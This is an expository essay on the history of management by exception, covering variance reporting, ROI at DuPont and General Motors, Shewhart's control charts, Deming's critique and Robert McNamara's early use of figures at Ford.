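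This gave the superintendent what Emerson's clerk had lacked and kept the overall picture that Taylor had wanted his manager to have. Harrison printed every increase in cost in red and every decrease in black. He set no numerical threshold and left the executive to judge which changes mattered.

Harrison's use of red ink drew more attention to bad results than to good ones. On his sheet, the $430 saved on material would appear in black and the $750 of waste in red, although the saving might explain the waste. To illustrate the exception principle, Harrison quotes a merchant in a book by George Horace Lorimer. The merchant tells his son to keep track of everything unusual, because an unusually good result has an unusually good man behind it. Harrison's own definition is narrower and refers to attention to "the abnormal and unfavorable condition".

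Harrison wanted faster reports as well as shorter ones. Monthly statements reached executives from five days to more than a month after the month ended, by which time an investigation was often of little use and a foreman could more easily explain away a problem. He recommended daily summaries of output, hours and machine use for the shop, and weekly figures for labour costs.

Cost accountants soon had more places to learn such methods. Martin records that the National Association of Cost Accountants was founded in 1919 and issued its own publications, and Harrison published his second book, *Standard Costs*, in 1930. Factories were slower to change. Fleischman and McLean report that a search of Taylor's archives identified only about eighty American businesses that had embraced scientific management, where one might have expected hundreds. Later researchers found no evidence that standard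 costing was widely used in the United States until after the Second World War, although several leading historians had assumed from the large literature that it was common.

By then, accountants had a ready-made explanation of what a variance report was for, and guides for managers still describe management by exception as a comparison of actual with expected costs. Harrison divided variances by cause, but the guides do not always do so. AccountingTools gives an example of a rule that applies to an expense as a whole and ignores any excess below $10,000. Under that rule, the factory could spend $20,000 on material that should cost $10,000 without the controller reporting anything.

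## Financial control of divisions at DuPont and General Motors

A variance report could warn a manager that a workshop had wasted material, but not whether the owners' money would have earned more in another business. DuPont, an American explosives manufacturer, had to answer that question once it began making lacquers, plastics and dyes as well. Hagley's *The Father of ROI* (2015), an article from the library that holds Donaldson Brown's papers, recounts how Brown supplied the answer in 1914. He was an electrical engineer who had sold explosives for the company and had just become its assistant treasurer, without any formal training in finance. He combined earnings, working capital, plant and property into one measure, return on investment (ROI), which is profit divided by the capital employed to earn it:

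ROI = (sales ÷ investment) × (profit ÷ sales)

Sales cancel out, so the formula gives the same result as dividing profit by investment. Brown kept them in because the two ratios help identify different problems. The first, turnover, measures sales per dollar of investment, and the second, margin, measures how much of each dollar of sales the business keeps as profit. Suppose a car division has sales of $200 million, a profit of $20 million and an investment of $100 million. Its turnover is 2 and its margin is 10%, so its ROI is 20%. The table shows two ways in which the ROI could fall to 16%.

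| | Sales ($m) | Profit ($m) | Investment ($m) | Turnover | Margin | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 200 | 20 | 100 | 2.0 | 10% | 20% |
| Costs rise by $4m | 200 | 16 | 100 | 2.0 | 8% | 16% |
| Stocks rise by $25m | 200 | 20 | 125 | 1.6 | 10% | 16% |

A superior can tell from the last column that something is wrong, but needs the two ratios to know whether to ask about costs or stocks. Brown divided each ratio further, for example to show how far selling expenses were reducing profits. Alfred Sloan, who later ran General Motors (GM), describes the method in his memoir. The CFO's *How Sloan built cars and value at General Motors* (1999) reprints a long extract from it. Brown derived his standards for expenses from past performance, adjusted for future plans, and compared them with actual results.

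### Maintenance and rejected projects

The division's manager can raise its ROI to 24% by postponing $4 million of maintenance. A clerk who reports only divisions below 20% will not report it. Taylor's assistant, who also marked especially good results, might ask about it. But if the division had lost $4 million through bad management and the manager had postponed maintenance to make up for it, the ROI would be exactly 20% and the assistant would notice nothing. If the machines break down the following year and cost an extra $6 million to repair, the ROI will drop to 14%. The exception then appears a year late, possibly after the manager responsible has moved to another job.

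ROI can also discourage a manager from investing. Suppose he could put $50 million into a project that earns 15%, and capital costs the firm 10%. The project would bring in $7.5 million a year and its capital would cost $5 million, leaving the firm $2.5 million better off. But the division would then earn $27.5 million on $150 million, and its ROI would fall from 20% to 18.3%. If his superiors judge him by ROI, he will refuse the project, and no report will list the refusal as an exception because there is no standard for profits the firm never earned. A manager whose division earns only 5% has the opposite incentive, and would gladly accept a project that earns 7%, even though that is less than the cost of capital.

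One remedy is residual income, which is profit minus a charge for the capital used. With a 10% charge, the division's residual income would rise from $10 million to $12.5 million if the manager accepted the project. It would also rise by $4 million if he postponed the maintenance, so residual income solves only one of the two problems.

Brown understood the investment problem. In a 1924 article that Sloan quotes, he wrote that management's object was "not necessarily the highest attainable rate of return" and that a business should keep expanding as long as each addition earned at least the cost of the extra capital. By that rule, the manager should accept the 15% project. Yet for a number of years GM sent each division manager a form showing his division's rank by rate of return. The CFO's commentary on the memoir calls this ranking the system's one flaw, because it gives managers who want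 to climb it a reason to turn down profitable investments.

### DuPont's chart room

DuPont's senior executives reviewed the results of every business, whether or not an exception had been reported. Hagley's *The DuPont Company's Chart Room* (2015) describes a room that the company set up in 1919, a few steps from the executives' offices in Wilmington, Delaware. Large charts showed each business's sales, expenses, earnings, assets and return on investment for the current year and the previous ten. Other charts gave monthly figures and forecasts.

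At first the charts hung in hinged frames like the pages of a notebook, and the executives rolled their chairs along as the presentation moved down the rack. By 1950 there were 350 charts, hung from a monorail that brought them in front of the audience. The company showed different charts at different meetings over a year. It later added tiered seating so that departmental managers could take part too.

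A chart of ten years' ROI makes a slow decline obvious, but a threshold can miss it. If a business's ROI falls by one percentage point a year, a rule that reports only changes of more than two points from the previous year will never report the decline, even after ROI has halved from 20% to 10%. The executives also saw charts for the businesses that were performing as expected, which gave them some idea of what was normal for each. But the charts did not show the condition of the machines, and a manager could raise ROI by postponing maintenance.

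DuPont used its chart room until the early 1970s, when its chief executive replaced the charts with printed booklets. GM adopted many of DuPont's financial practices, but the GM Heritage Center has found no record that GM had a chart room.

### How General Motors controlled its divisions

GM had grown by buying companies and leaving their managers to run them. According to *Business History and Recent Economic Theory* (Raff and Temin, 1991), it had no systematic financial reporting, and many factory managers could commit the corporation's money without any real control. The depression of 1920 left it with far too much inventory. DuPont, its largest shareholder, wanted to use its resources more sensibly but found very little usable data. Brown moved to GM as vice-president of finance in 1921.

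Sloan, who became president of General Motors in 1923, wanted the divisions to run themselves without headquarters losing control. His solution was close to Taylor's principle. He wrote that if headquarters could review and judge a division's performance, it could safely leave the operations to the men in charge. Every division manager submitted monthly results, which the central finance office put on standard forms. When the results were unsatisfactory, Sloan or another executive discussed them with the manager. Sloan also carried a little black book on visits. It contained past figures and forecasts for each division and, for the car divisions, their position against competitors.

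Such reports are useful only if the divisions use the same accounting methods and report honestly. GM therefore standardised its accounts in 1921 and issued a common accounting manual in 1923. It also made each division's comptroller, or chief accountant, answer to both the division manager and the corporation's comptroller. Johnson (1978) notes in *Management Accounting in an Early Multidivisional Organization* that no other GM officials had two superiors. A division manager who wanted to charge this year's repairs to next year would have needed the help of a comptroller who also reported to headquarters.

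Headquarters also had to judge results in an industry whose sales rose and fell sharply. Brown's method based prices on standard volume, the output expected in an average year. Suppose the car division's standard volume is 100,000 cars. Each car needs $1,400 of materials, labour and other variable costs, and the division has fixed costs of $40 million a year, or $400 per car at standard volume. To earn 20% on its $100 million investment, it needs a profit of $200 per car, so the standard price is $2,000. If it sells only 80,000 cars at that price, its profit drops to $8 million and its ROI to 8%. If it sells 120,000, its ROI rises to 32%.

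A division's profit alone is a poor measure of its manager's performance, because it also depends on sales volume. GM used flexible budgets, which let headquarters calculate how much profit a division should make at a given volume. Suppose a division was expected to make $20 million, but it sold only 80,000 cars and made $5 million. If the budgeted profit at that volume was $8 million, then $12 million of the shortfall came from low sales and only $3 million from higher costs or lower prices.

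The standard appears to have been realistic. Harlow Curtice, then GM's president, testified that average production from 1928 to 1957 was within 7% of standard volume. The overall target was a 20% return. Johnson infers that this applied to the corporation's earnings after tax and central expenses, so the divisions' own targets must have been considerably higher.

Each division forecast its sales, costs and capital needs for the coming year. Albert Bradley, one of Brown's colleagues, told a management conference in 1926 that GM used its forecasts to prepare a balance sheet and an income statement. It then prepared new ones every day during the month, so he could tell his audience that afternoon where the corporation had stood at the close of business the day before.

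GM also tried to stop managers putting their own divisions first. Raff and Temin describe how it switched from basing executives' bonuses on their divisions' results to basing them on the whole corporation's results. In 1923 it went further and let top executives buy GM shares for a small initial payment, with the rest to come from future bonuses. They could not sell the shares without the corporation's approval. Owning shares gave them a reason to accept the 15% project even if it hurt their division's ranking, but the scheme covered only top executives whom GM expected to stay for their whole careers.

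### The overproduction crisis of 1924

The new controls did not prevent another crisis in 1924, when sales did not rise in the spring as usual and dealers were left with large stocks of unsold cars. According to Wright's *Mr. Sloan, Harley Earl and dynamic obsolescence*, a chapter of a history of the American car industry, Sloan ordered the divisions to cut production and lay off workers. Johnson attributes the crisis to some division managers being too optimistic. Headquarters had not coordinated the divisions' sales plans before the crisis, and it took their forecasts more seriously afterwards.

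Comparing a division's results with its forecast is a poor check on an optimistic forecast, because a car maker sells to dealers, not drivers. Suppose the car division forecasts sales of 125,000 cars and persuades its dealers to take that many, but customers buy only 100,000. The division will report the sales it predicted, a profit of $35 million and an ROI of 35%, while 25,000 cars sit unsold on dealers' lots. If demand is the same the next year, the dealers will sell those cars first and order only 75,000, and the division's ROI will fall to 5%.

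A director who looked only at GM's annual return would have concluded that 1924 was an ordinary year. Wright reports that sales were far below those of 1923 but that the company still earned a 20% return. He regards this as a success for Brown's pricing method, and points out that dealers and workers bore most of the hardship.

Sloan also gathered information by visiting dealers. During the 1920s he and several colleagues travelled in a private railroad car to almost every city in the United States, visiting five to ten dealers a day. The Rational Walk's *My Years with General Motors* (2023), a review of his memoir, quotes his explanation that the visits were particularly effective because "we knew so little about the facts of distribution in the field". He took notes and studied them when he got home, and much of what he learned led to changes in GM's agreements with its dealers.

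Brown also had dealers report to the company every ten days, a system other car makers soon copied. Headquarters could then compare production with sales to customers, and a gap of 25,000 cars would show up within weeks. The reports could cover every dealer in the country, including those Sloan had no time to visit. However, a dealer filling in a form is less likely than one talking to the president to mention a problem the form doesn't include.

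O'Brien (1997), in *The Importance of Adjusting Production to Sales in the Early Automobile Industry*, presents evidence that Ford developed methods for keeping production in line with sales before GM did. He argues that GM could overtake Ford only after it began to adopt similar methods in 1924.

### Did financial targets do the damage?

The historian H. Thomas Johnson later argued that DuPont's early executives used ROI wisely and that their successors did not. According to his *Managing by Remote Control* (1991), the early executives had monthly figures for the income and ROI of every operating unit in the decade before 1920, but seem never to have imposed either as a target on the managers of explosives plants. Those managers had targets for direct costs, prompt delivery, quality, safety and their use of labour, material and power. They also had to train customers to handle a very dangerous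 product. Senior executives took responsibility for the financial results themselves.

In the 1920s, DuPont and General Motors began to use return on investment to judge the managers of whole divisions. After the 1950s, companies imposed financial targets on plant managers and supervisors as well, and Johnson objects mainly to this later practice. He compares it to telling the staff of an oil refinery to come in from the plant and run it by the lights on the control board. Staff whose pay depends on the lights will learn to manipulate them.

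One of his examples involves unsold stock. Accounting rules spread a factory's fixed costs over all the goods it makes, and deduct from profit only the share belonging to goods it has sold. Suppose the car division makes 125,000 cars but sells only 100,000. Each car carries $320 of fixed cost instead of $400, so $8 million of fixed cost moves into the stock and reported profit rises from $20 million to $28 million. The accounts value the stock at $43 million. If headquarters supplies the cash to build it, the division's investment rises to $143 million and its ROI is 19.6%, almost on target, even though 25,000 cars have no buyer. The problem would show up in Brown's two ratios, because the margin has risen to 14% while turnover has dropped from 2 to 1.4.

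Supervisors had a similar incentive. Many firms credited a department with a standard number of hours for everything it produced, whether or not anyone wanted it. Departments therefore ran large batches to avoid losing time changing over machines. Johnson writes that hours spent on rework often counted too, so people sometimes put in hours making defective goods.

The evidence that this caused the decline of American manufacturing is thinner. Johnson's most dramatic case is Burgmaster, a machine-tool maker that grew for twenty years under the engineer who founded it. A conglomerate bought it in the mid-1960s, and over the next twenty years it declined into bankruptcy under managers who ran it by financial results. But Burgmaster's owners and leaders changed along with its controls, and foreign competition increased in the same period.

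Peter Tufano of Harvard Business School, commenting on Johnson's chapter in the same volume, also doubted that the earlier period was so different. He pointed out that a child who never learns her IQ may still be affected by it if her parents know the score and treat her accordingly. He cited Margaret Levenstein's research on Dow Chemical, which suggests that operating managers there were judged by financial results, and acted with those results in mind, even though they could not see the figures. Tufano added that delivery and output targets could also lead a manager to build up too much stock. He argued that telling managers to look after people and processes does not help them decide what to do when two goals conflict.

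In *General Motors*, a study of the company from 1909 to 1940, Maielli and Haslam likewise find that many features of a firm run for financial results were already present in its early history. That makes it harder to blame a change in the 1950s. But the same measure may do more harm in some conditions than in others. Martin summarises a 1984 article in which the accounting scholar Robert Kaplan suggested that the trouble appeared late because managers in the 1920s and 1930s had been under less pressure to produce short-term profits and had changed jobs less often. Later managers, he suggested, were more likely to receive bonuses and less likely to understand their firm's products and processes. The frequency of job changes matters because a manager who expects to run the same plant for fifteen years will have to deal with any machines he neglects.

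### What Freeland found in the archives

GM became the standard example of a corporation in which headquarters made long-range plans and watched the results, while division managers ran daily operations. The sociologist Robert Freeland expected to find that structure when he examined internal memos and executives' papers, many of them unavailable to earlier researchers. He argues in *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation* that it existed only briefly in the 1920s, and that division managers helped plan and allocate money for most of the decades in which GM prospered.

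DuPont's representatives objected for years to operating executives sitting on General Motors' policy committees, and Sloan defended the practice. In his memoir he wrote that operating executives should stay off these committees, and described departures from this rule as exceptions. But in a 1945 letter he praised a committee that approved policy, authorised spending and reviewed the divisions' results. Every division was represented on it, and the five car divisions were represented directly. He wrote that he could not conceive of a more scientific way to apply the organisation's combined ability to a problem.

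Sloan's executives could therefore question a division manager about next year's plans as well as last month's results. Before any figure had crossed a threshold, the manager could explain that a 24% return came from postponed maintenance, or that the forecast was too high. Freeland argues that the arrangement succeeded because orders and rewards cannot run a large company without the consent of its managers, who were more willing to carry out plans they had helped to make.

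In 1958, after the most profitable decade in its history, GM adopted the textbook structure and removed division managers from planning. Freeland argues that this caused internal conflict that played a key role in the company's decline. The sequence fits his argument, but the decline was slow and had other causes. Foreign makers of small cars had begun to take customers in the mid-1950s, before the reform, and the 1973 oil embargo reduced demand for GM's large cars. GM still had 46% of the American market in 1980.

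Helper and Henderson (2014), who studied GM's fall from that share to 20% in 2009, put more weight on poor design, poor quality and low productivity. They list the company's faith in financial criteria as one possible reason it was so slow to learn from Toyota. Another is its belief that each level of the hierarchy could have its own expertise with very little overlap, an arrangement that is optimal in Garicano's original model.

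GM's plant in Fremont, California, was one of its least productive, and more than a fifth of the workers were often absent without excuse. GM knew the plant was an exception but did not know how to fix it, and closed it. In 1984 GM and Toyota formed a joint venture there, and 99% of the new assembly workers came from the old plant's workforce. Using Toyota's methods, they reached productivity and quality comparable to those of Toyota's plants in Japan.

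## Which deviations matter: control charts and Deming's critique

Anyone who manages by exception has to decide how large a deviation must be to count as an exception. Harrison left this to the executive's judgement, and Sloan took up whatever results he found unsatisfactory. Accountants later tended to use a round percentage. In *An Evaluation of Conventional and Statistical Methods of Accounting Variance Control*, Koehler (1967) reviewed some forty textbooks and found that most never explained how to recognise a variance worth investigating. A few used 10% of the standard, and none mentioned chance as a possible cause. The National Association of Accountants had published a sample form for explaining variances, on which the first explanation was "No reason, variance less than 10 per cent."

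A fixed percentage threshold ignores how much each cost normally varies. In an example that Koehler repeats, a firm overspends by $10,000 on both snow removal, budgeted at $10,000, and fire insurance, budgeted at $100,000. A bad winter may explain the 100% overrun on snow removal. The 10% overrun on insurance may deserve a closer look, because premiums don't depend on the weather.

### Shewhart's control chart

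Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone system, had met the same problem in its factories. Around 1920 it learned that adjusting a manufacturing process after every departure from the average could make the product less uniform. But some departures pointed to a fault that needed correcting. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008), the company asked the physicist Walter Shewhart how to tell the two situations apart. He answered in May 1924 with a sketch of a control chart. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reprints the accompanying memo, which presents the chart as a new form of inspection report that would give accurate information at a glance.

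Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, explains the idea by asking the reader to write the letter *a* several times, trying to make every copy the same. The copies will differ because of the paper, the pencil, the hand and many other small influences. These are common causes, which are always present. A broken pencil would be a special cause, an identifiable influence from outside the normal variation. Shewhart called the two kinds "chance" and "assignable" causes. Lewis later defined an exception in much the same way as a special cause.

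A control chart separates the two by measuring how much the process varies when nothing unusual is happening:

1. An inspector takes measurements in small groups, such as four at a time, and keeps them in the order in which he took them.
2. He calculates the average of each group and the standard deviation within the groups. The standard deviation measures the typical distance of a result from the average, and is the square root of the statistical variance.
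3. He draws a line at the overall average and a limit three standard deviations above and below it, using the standard deviation of whatever he plots. An average of four measurements varies only half as much as a single measurement, so its limits are half as far away.
4. He looks for a special cause when a point falls outside the limits, and otherwise leaves the process alone.

Control limits are calculated from the variation within small groups of measurements because special causes would otherwise widen the limits meant to detect them. Shewhart gives 204 measurements of the electrical resistance of a new insulating material. Their standard deviation was 465 megohms overall, but only about 328 within groups of four. Limits for group averages based on the smaller figure are about 490 megohms from the centre line, compared with almost 700 if based on the larger one.

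Several group averages fell outside the narrower limits. The engineers looked for causes, found several and removed them, and in the next series every point fell within the limits. Because the material was important, they kept looking for more causes of variation but found none.

### The same defect rate in two products

Shewhart's figures for two kinds of telephone apparatus show how the limits differ from a fixed percentage. If a share p of the items is defective on average and inspectors examine n items a month, the standard deviation of the share found defective each month is √(p(1−p)/n).

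| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share defective | 1.09% | 0.95% |
| Average number inspected each month | 483 | 149 |
| Standard deviation | 0.47 points | 0.79 points |
| Upper limit | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Worst month | 15 of 498 (3.0%) | 3 of 99 (3.0%) |

The worst month was an exception for type A but not for type B, although the defect rates were almost identical. Type B's three defective items came from a small sample and could easily have been bad luck. Engineers later found at least some of the causes of type A's bad months.

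Shewhart also reports one of the first large trials, on about thirty items that the telephone company used in the millions. Between 1923–24 and 1926, as engineers removed the special causes, the proportion of results under control rose from 68% to 84% and the average defect rate fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway, but the engineers did find causes where the charts indicated a problem.

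Shewhart set his control limits at three standard deviations to balance the cost of looking for trouble that did not exist against the cost of overlooking trouble that did. He based the number on experience in many factories, which suggested that three was about right, and did not derive it from a theorem. The American war standards of 1941 and 1942 used the same limit, and it remained the usual practice in American industry.

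### How long a problem can stay hidden

If a stable measure follows the normal distribution, 0.27% of its points fall more than three standard deviations from the mean by chance. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, gives this as one false alarm for every 370 points.

Misses are more common than one might expect from this low figure. If the average of a process rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations away, and each point has about a 2.3% chance of falling above it. On average, it takes 1/0.0228, or about 44 points, to get one above the limit.

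The table applies the same calculation to a manager who checks 100 measures every week, with one point for each.

| Threshold in standard deviations | False alarms a week if all 100 are stable | Average weeks until a shift of one standard deviation shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 44 |

With limits at one standard deviation, the manager would make 32 pointless enquiries a week, and would probably soon stop, as operators do in an alarm flood. With limits at three, he would make about one a month, but a moderate problem could last ten months before he heard of it. A large problem, such as a shift of three standard deviations, would put half the points outside the limit, so he would hear of it in two weeks on average.

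The manager can detect changes sooner by using more information. If each point is the average of four measurements, a shift of one standard deviation in the measurements is two standard deviations on the chart, and takes about six points to show instead of 44. Shewhart later recommended watching for runs, such as seven points in a row on the same side of the centre line. A stable process produces such a run in any given seven points only once in 64 times. A run of seven falling points would also have exposed the slow decline in ROI that a rule based on changes from the previous year would miss.

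These extra tests cause more false alarms. According to SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL*, the documentation for a statistics program, applying eight tests together cuts the average number of points needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 43.9 to 9.7, but multiplies false alarms by 4.2. The manager with 100 measures would get about one false alarm a week, which seems acceptable if investigating it takes ten minutes but not if it means stopping a production line.

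### When is an investigation worth its cost?

Accountants tried to include that price in the rule itself. Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke (1961), in *A use of probability and statistics in performance evaluation*, proposed comparing the cost of an investigation with what it could be expected to save. A manager should investigate when

probability of a correctable cause × saving from correcting it > cost of investigating

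If an investigation costs $500 and correcting the problem would save $4,000, a manager should investigate whenever the probability of a correctable cause is above 500/4,000, or 12.5%. The manager would then be right to investigate many deviations that probably have no correctable cause.

The threshold can be much lower. In another example, which Koehler reproduces, a firm spends $13,000 against an annual budget of $10,000. The excess is only half a standard deviation, so Shewhart would have ignored it. But an investigation costs $40, and if the excess has a correctable cause, removing that cause would save about $9,000 over four years. The manager should investigate if there is even a 0.5% probability of finding such a cause.

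The hard part is estimating that probability. Gribbin (1989), in *Analysis of the Distribution Properties of Cost Variances*, reports the accounting scholar Thomas Dyckman's objection that the 1961 rule ignored what managers already knew about how often a process went wrong. The probability that something is wrong depends on how common faults are, as well as on how often chance alone would produce the same result. If chance produces a certain excess in only 2.3% of months, the probability of a fault is therefore not necessarily 97.7%.

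Suppose a fault is present in 50 months out of 1,000, and half of those months, 25, show an excess of at least two standard deviations. Chance alone produces an excess that large in about 22 of the other 950 months. An excess of this size therefore has a 53% probability of reflecting a fault, and a $500 investigation is clearly worthwhile. If faults occur in only five months out of 1,000, two or three of about 25 such excesses reflect a fault, or 10%, so the manager should not investigate.

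### Why firms kept their simple rules

By the mid-1970s accountants had many such methods to choose from. Kaplan (1975) surveyed them in *Significance and Investigation of Cost Variances*. According to Gribbin's summary, Kaplan classified the rules by whether they used one observation or several and whether they took account of the costs and benefits of investigating. The 10% rule uses one observation and ignores costs. Another method adds up departures from the standard over many periods, so that small ones in the same direction eventually attract attention. The most elaborate rules, including one of Kaplan's own, revise the probability of a fault every month and allow for the cost of future investigations.

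The elaborate rules may not have been worth the trouble. In Koehler's invented example of fifty meat cutters who each butchered twenty cows, every statistical rule he tried beat the 10% rule. But when Robert Magee compared seven rules in a 1976 simulation, Kaplan's rule did best, and investigating anything more than two standard deviations over standard did almost as well. In a field experiment two years later, Fred Jacobs found no consistent winner, though rules that used several observations did somewhat better as a group. To use Kaplan's rule, a firm would have had to estimate how often each process failed and what each failure cost, and then pay someone to program the calculation.

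Real costs also often fail to follow a normal distribution. Gribbin examined weekly labour variances from fourteen departments of a factory. One test rejected normality in six of them, and in twelve when he expressed the variances as percentages of standard cost. *Distributional Testing of Data from Manufacturing Processes* (1980) warned that using daily data with ordinary statistical methods had overlooked drawbacks, and suggested using weekly data or limits that hold for any distribution. Without assuming normality, a manager can be sure only that no more than one point in nine will fall outside three standard deviations. With 100 measures, that could in theory mean eleven false alarms a week instead of one a month.

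Hoang and Quick (1993), in *A Study of the Establishment of Cost and Schedule Variance Thresholds*, looked for firms and offices that used these methods on large American defence contracts. They interviewed a small number of people who had helped to set thresholds, and found none who used the methods. Managers relied on experience or copied the thresholds from an earlier contract, and few seemed to know of any theory on the subject.

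Hoang and Quick also describe a 1984 survey of twelve contractors and twelve government offices. The contractors complained that tight thresholds made them write too many explanations. The government staff were more concerned about the explanations themselves, which they thought were generally poor. Better statistics would have reduced the number of explanations, but would not have made contractors more willing to explain delays.

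### The red bead experiment

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who edited Shewhart's second book and lectured on his methods in Japan in 1950, thought managers treated nearly every bad result as if somebody had caused it, which was a more basic mistake than choosing the wrong threshold. He demonstrated this with a game in which volunteers played factory workers. Each dipped a paddle with 50 holes into a box of beads, of which typically 20% were red, and every red bead counted as a defect. Deming played the manager and blamed the workers for their red beads, while rigid procedures prevented them from suggesting improvements.

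On average, a worker draws ten red beads. The standard deviation is √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 2.8, so the control limits are about 1.5 and 18.5. One worker can draw five and another fifteen even though both work the same way. With six workers, the gap between the best and the worst averages about seven beads a round. A manager who asks for an explanation from anyone more than 20% above the average will question about one worker every round.

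The manager may also conclude that his interventions work. A worker who has just drawn sixteen red beads will probably draw fewer next time, whether or not the manager shouts at him, while one who has just won a prize for drawing four will probably draw more and may appear to have become lazy.

The Deming Institute's *Red Bead Experiment* presents the game as evidence against ranking people by past performance. Olsen, writing for teachers, concludes that managers too easily blame workers for faults in the system. But the game's workers have no skill to exercise, so the game shows how chance can mislead a manager but not how much real workers differ. A control chart would help answer that question, because a worker consistently worse than the rest would eventually produce points outside the limits.

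Even then, the worker might not be the cause. Martin reports that Deming used four paddles over the years, with long-run averages of 11.3, 9.6, 9.2 and 9.4 red beads. A manager who compared someone using the first paddle with someone using the third would find a real and lasting difference of about two beads, caused by the equipment.

### Correcting every error

In Deming's funnel experiment, an operator drops marbles through a funnel onto a target on a table. The marbles scatter even if the funnel stays directly above the target. The operator tries to improve his aim by moving the funnel after every drop. If a marble lands two inches to the right of the target, he moves the funnel two inches to the left of where it was. These adjustments double the variance of the landing points compared with leaving the funnel still.

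To see why, measure positions along one line, with the target at 0. If the funnel is at f and the random error of the drop is e, the marble lands at f + e. The operator moves the funnel back by that distance:

new position = f − (f + e) = −e

The funnel's old position has cancelled out, and its new position is off target by exactly the last random error. The next drop has its own error, e′, so the marble lands at e′ − e. The two errors are independent and each has a statistical variance of σ², so

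statistical variance of the landing point = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

When a process varies only by chance, correcting for the whole of each error doubles the variance, which raises the standard deviation by 41%. Correcting for half of each error still raises the variance by a third. A manager does much the same if he cuts a depot's next fuel allowance by the amount it happened to overspend by chance.

This result assumes that the funnel starts above the target and moves only when the operator moves it. Suppose the standard deviation is one inch and somebody knocks the funnel three inches to the side. If the operator leaves it there, the average squared distance from the target will be 1 + 3², or 10. If he corrects every error, it will be 2. Constant correction is then far better than doing nothing, but moving the funnel back once and leaving it alone would be better still. A control chart is meant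 to show when the funnel needs to be moved back.

*Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, Reshef's notes on Deming's last book, uses "tampering" and "managing by results" interchangeably to mean harmful changes made in reaction to chance events. Ordinary variance reports encourage such changes. Martin, summarizing an article on cost variances, points out that these reports don't show whether common or special causes are responsible, so users tend to treat every variance as if it had a special cause.

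### Exceptions from a target and exceptions from a process

Deming objected to measuring exceptions from a target or forecast, but not to measuring them from the process itself, as a control chart does. Suppose one of the delivery firm's depots delivers an average of 8% of its parcels late each week, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so its control limits are 5% and 11%. Head office wants no more than 6% late.

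| Late parcels in a week | Compared with the 6% target | Compared with the control limits |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Acceptable | Exception, possibly an improvement worth copying |
| 9% | Exception | Routine flow |
| 12% | Exception | Exception |

If nothing at the depot changes, it will miss the target in about 51 weeks of the year. Its head will have to explain each miss, although the explanation is always that the depot as it now works cannot meet the target. He may also be tempted to change what he counts as late. With the control chart, the manager would instead look into the two weeks in which something unusual probably happened, including the good one.

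Defenders of targets can reply, as Emerson did to comparisons with previous costs, that a chart based on past results makes past performance the standard, however poor it was. A control chart of the Midvale machinists' output before Taylor's time study would probably have shown a stable process at half the rate they later reached. Customers also expect their parcels on time, and they will not be satisfied to learn that 8% are normally late.

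Deming could answer that Taylor set a higher target but also changed how the job was planned and paid, and that without such changes a target gives people no way to meet it. But this argument concerns what should accompany a target, and a manager still needs some reason to start looking for a better method.

Shewhart used both kinds of comparison. He compared a manufacturer's standard to a bull's-eye, and he had separate tests for whether a process was stable and whether it still met an accepted standard. In one of his examples, the data passed the first test and failed the second. Koehler proposed making the two agree by setting the standard at the average that a process achieves when only chance affects it. This would remove most of the false alarms, and it would also make the depot's standard 8% late.

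### Stable and bad

A process can therefore be poor for years without producing an exception. In the bead game, a fifth of the output is defective, yet nearly every point is inside the control limits. If absence at GM's Fremont plant had been equally high every week, a control chart of attendance would have shown no exception, and GM could have seen the problem only by comparing the plant with others.

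Once engineers have removed every special cause, only a new process can reduce the remaining variation, and workers usually cannot introduce one. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), Deming argued that achieving statistical control should be part of a production worker's job description. He wanted management to measure how much of the remaining trouble came from causes that only management could act on, and then to act on them.

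Management by exception tends to send the superior the problems produced by special causes, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of steel, although the people nearby can often deal with them. It also tends to leave common causes with subordinates who have no authority to change them. The workers in the bead game can see every day that a fifth of the beads are red, but only the manager can buy different beads.

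## Managing from reported figures under Robert McNamara

Robert McNamara ran the Ford Motor Company and then the US Department of Defense. He had to judge distant factories and a war in Asia largely from reported figures, whereas the manager in Deming's bead game could watch the workers draw their beads.

Many of these figures were totals, such as the number of enemy soldiers killed in a month. Unlike exception reports, totals are not filtered against a standard. But people who read either kind of report are far from the work and judge it by what is reported, so a subordinate who wants their approval can make the report look better without improving the work.

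### The Whiz Kids at Ford

McNamara had taught at Harvard Business School before serving in the wartime Office of Statistical Control, which supplied Army Air Forces generals with data on aircraft, personnel and munitions. In 1946 Henry Ford II, the young president of Ford, hired ten Statistical Control officers as a group. They became known as the Whiz Kids, and none had ever been inside a car plant.

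Ford's accounting was too poor to reveal how fast the company was losing cash, according to *Assets, Organizations, Strategies, and Traditions* (Hounshell, 1999), a study based on the company's archives. Its market share had fallen from about 42% in 1930 to below 20% in 1941. Ford's own account, *Whiz Kids*, adds that the company estimated its expenses by weighing or measuring sacks of invoices. This may be company legend, but it fits the disorder Hounshell describes.

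McNamara and two colleagues prepared the company's first financial review. The group then built a control system that tracked financial and many other kinds of performance, all in numbers. McNamara had learned Donaldson Brown's ROI method at Harvard. He became controller in 1949 and president in 1960.

Ford recovered, but it is hard to say how much the new controls contributed. The company had also recruited experienced managers from General Motors, and the whole industry was booming. American factories sold 2.1 million cars in 1946 and 7.9 million in 1955.

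### The engine dispute of 1949

Ford's archives contain one well-documented case in which McNamara presented his figures to people who knew the work. In November 1949 the company's executive committee approved a $187.4 million plan that included two new engine plants, each run by a different car division. McNamara belonged to the committee that had proposed the plan. Two weeks later he circulated a memo saying that his office had found a way to save about $46 million.

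McNamara's alternative would have relaxed a rule against obtaining more than half of any major component from the huge River Rouge plant near Detroit. Ford had adopted the rule because of strikes, including one that lasted 24 days that May. At the next meeting Delmar Harder, the head of manufacturing, went through the costs of McNamara's plan point by point, and the committee rejected its main elements. Hounshell concludes that the plan came from numerical analysis without operating experience and would not have worked.

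The challenge still led the committee to replace the two new plants with a single larger one, which was expected to produce cheaper engines. Hounshell suspects that McNamara helped arrange this compromise, but the minutes omit the discussion.

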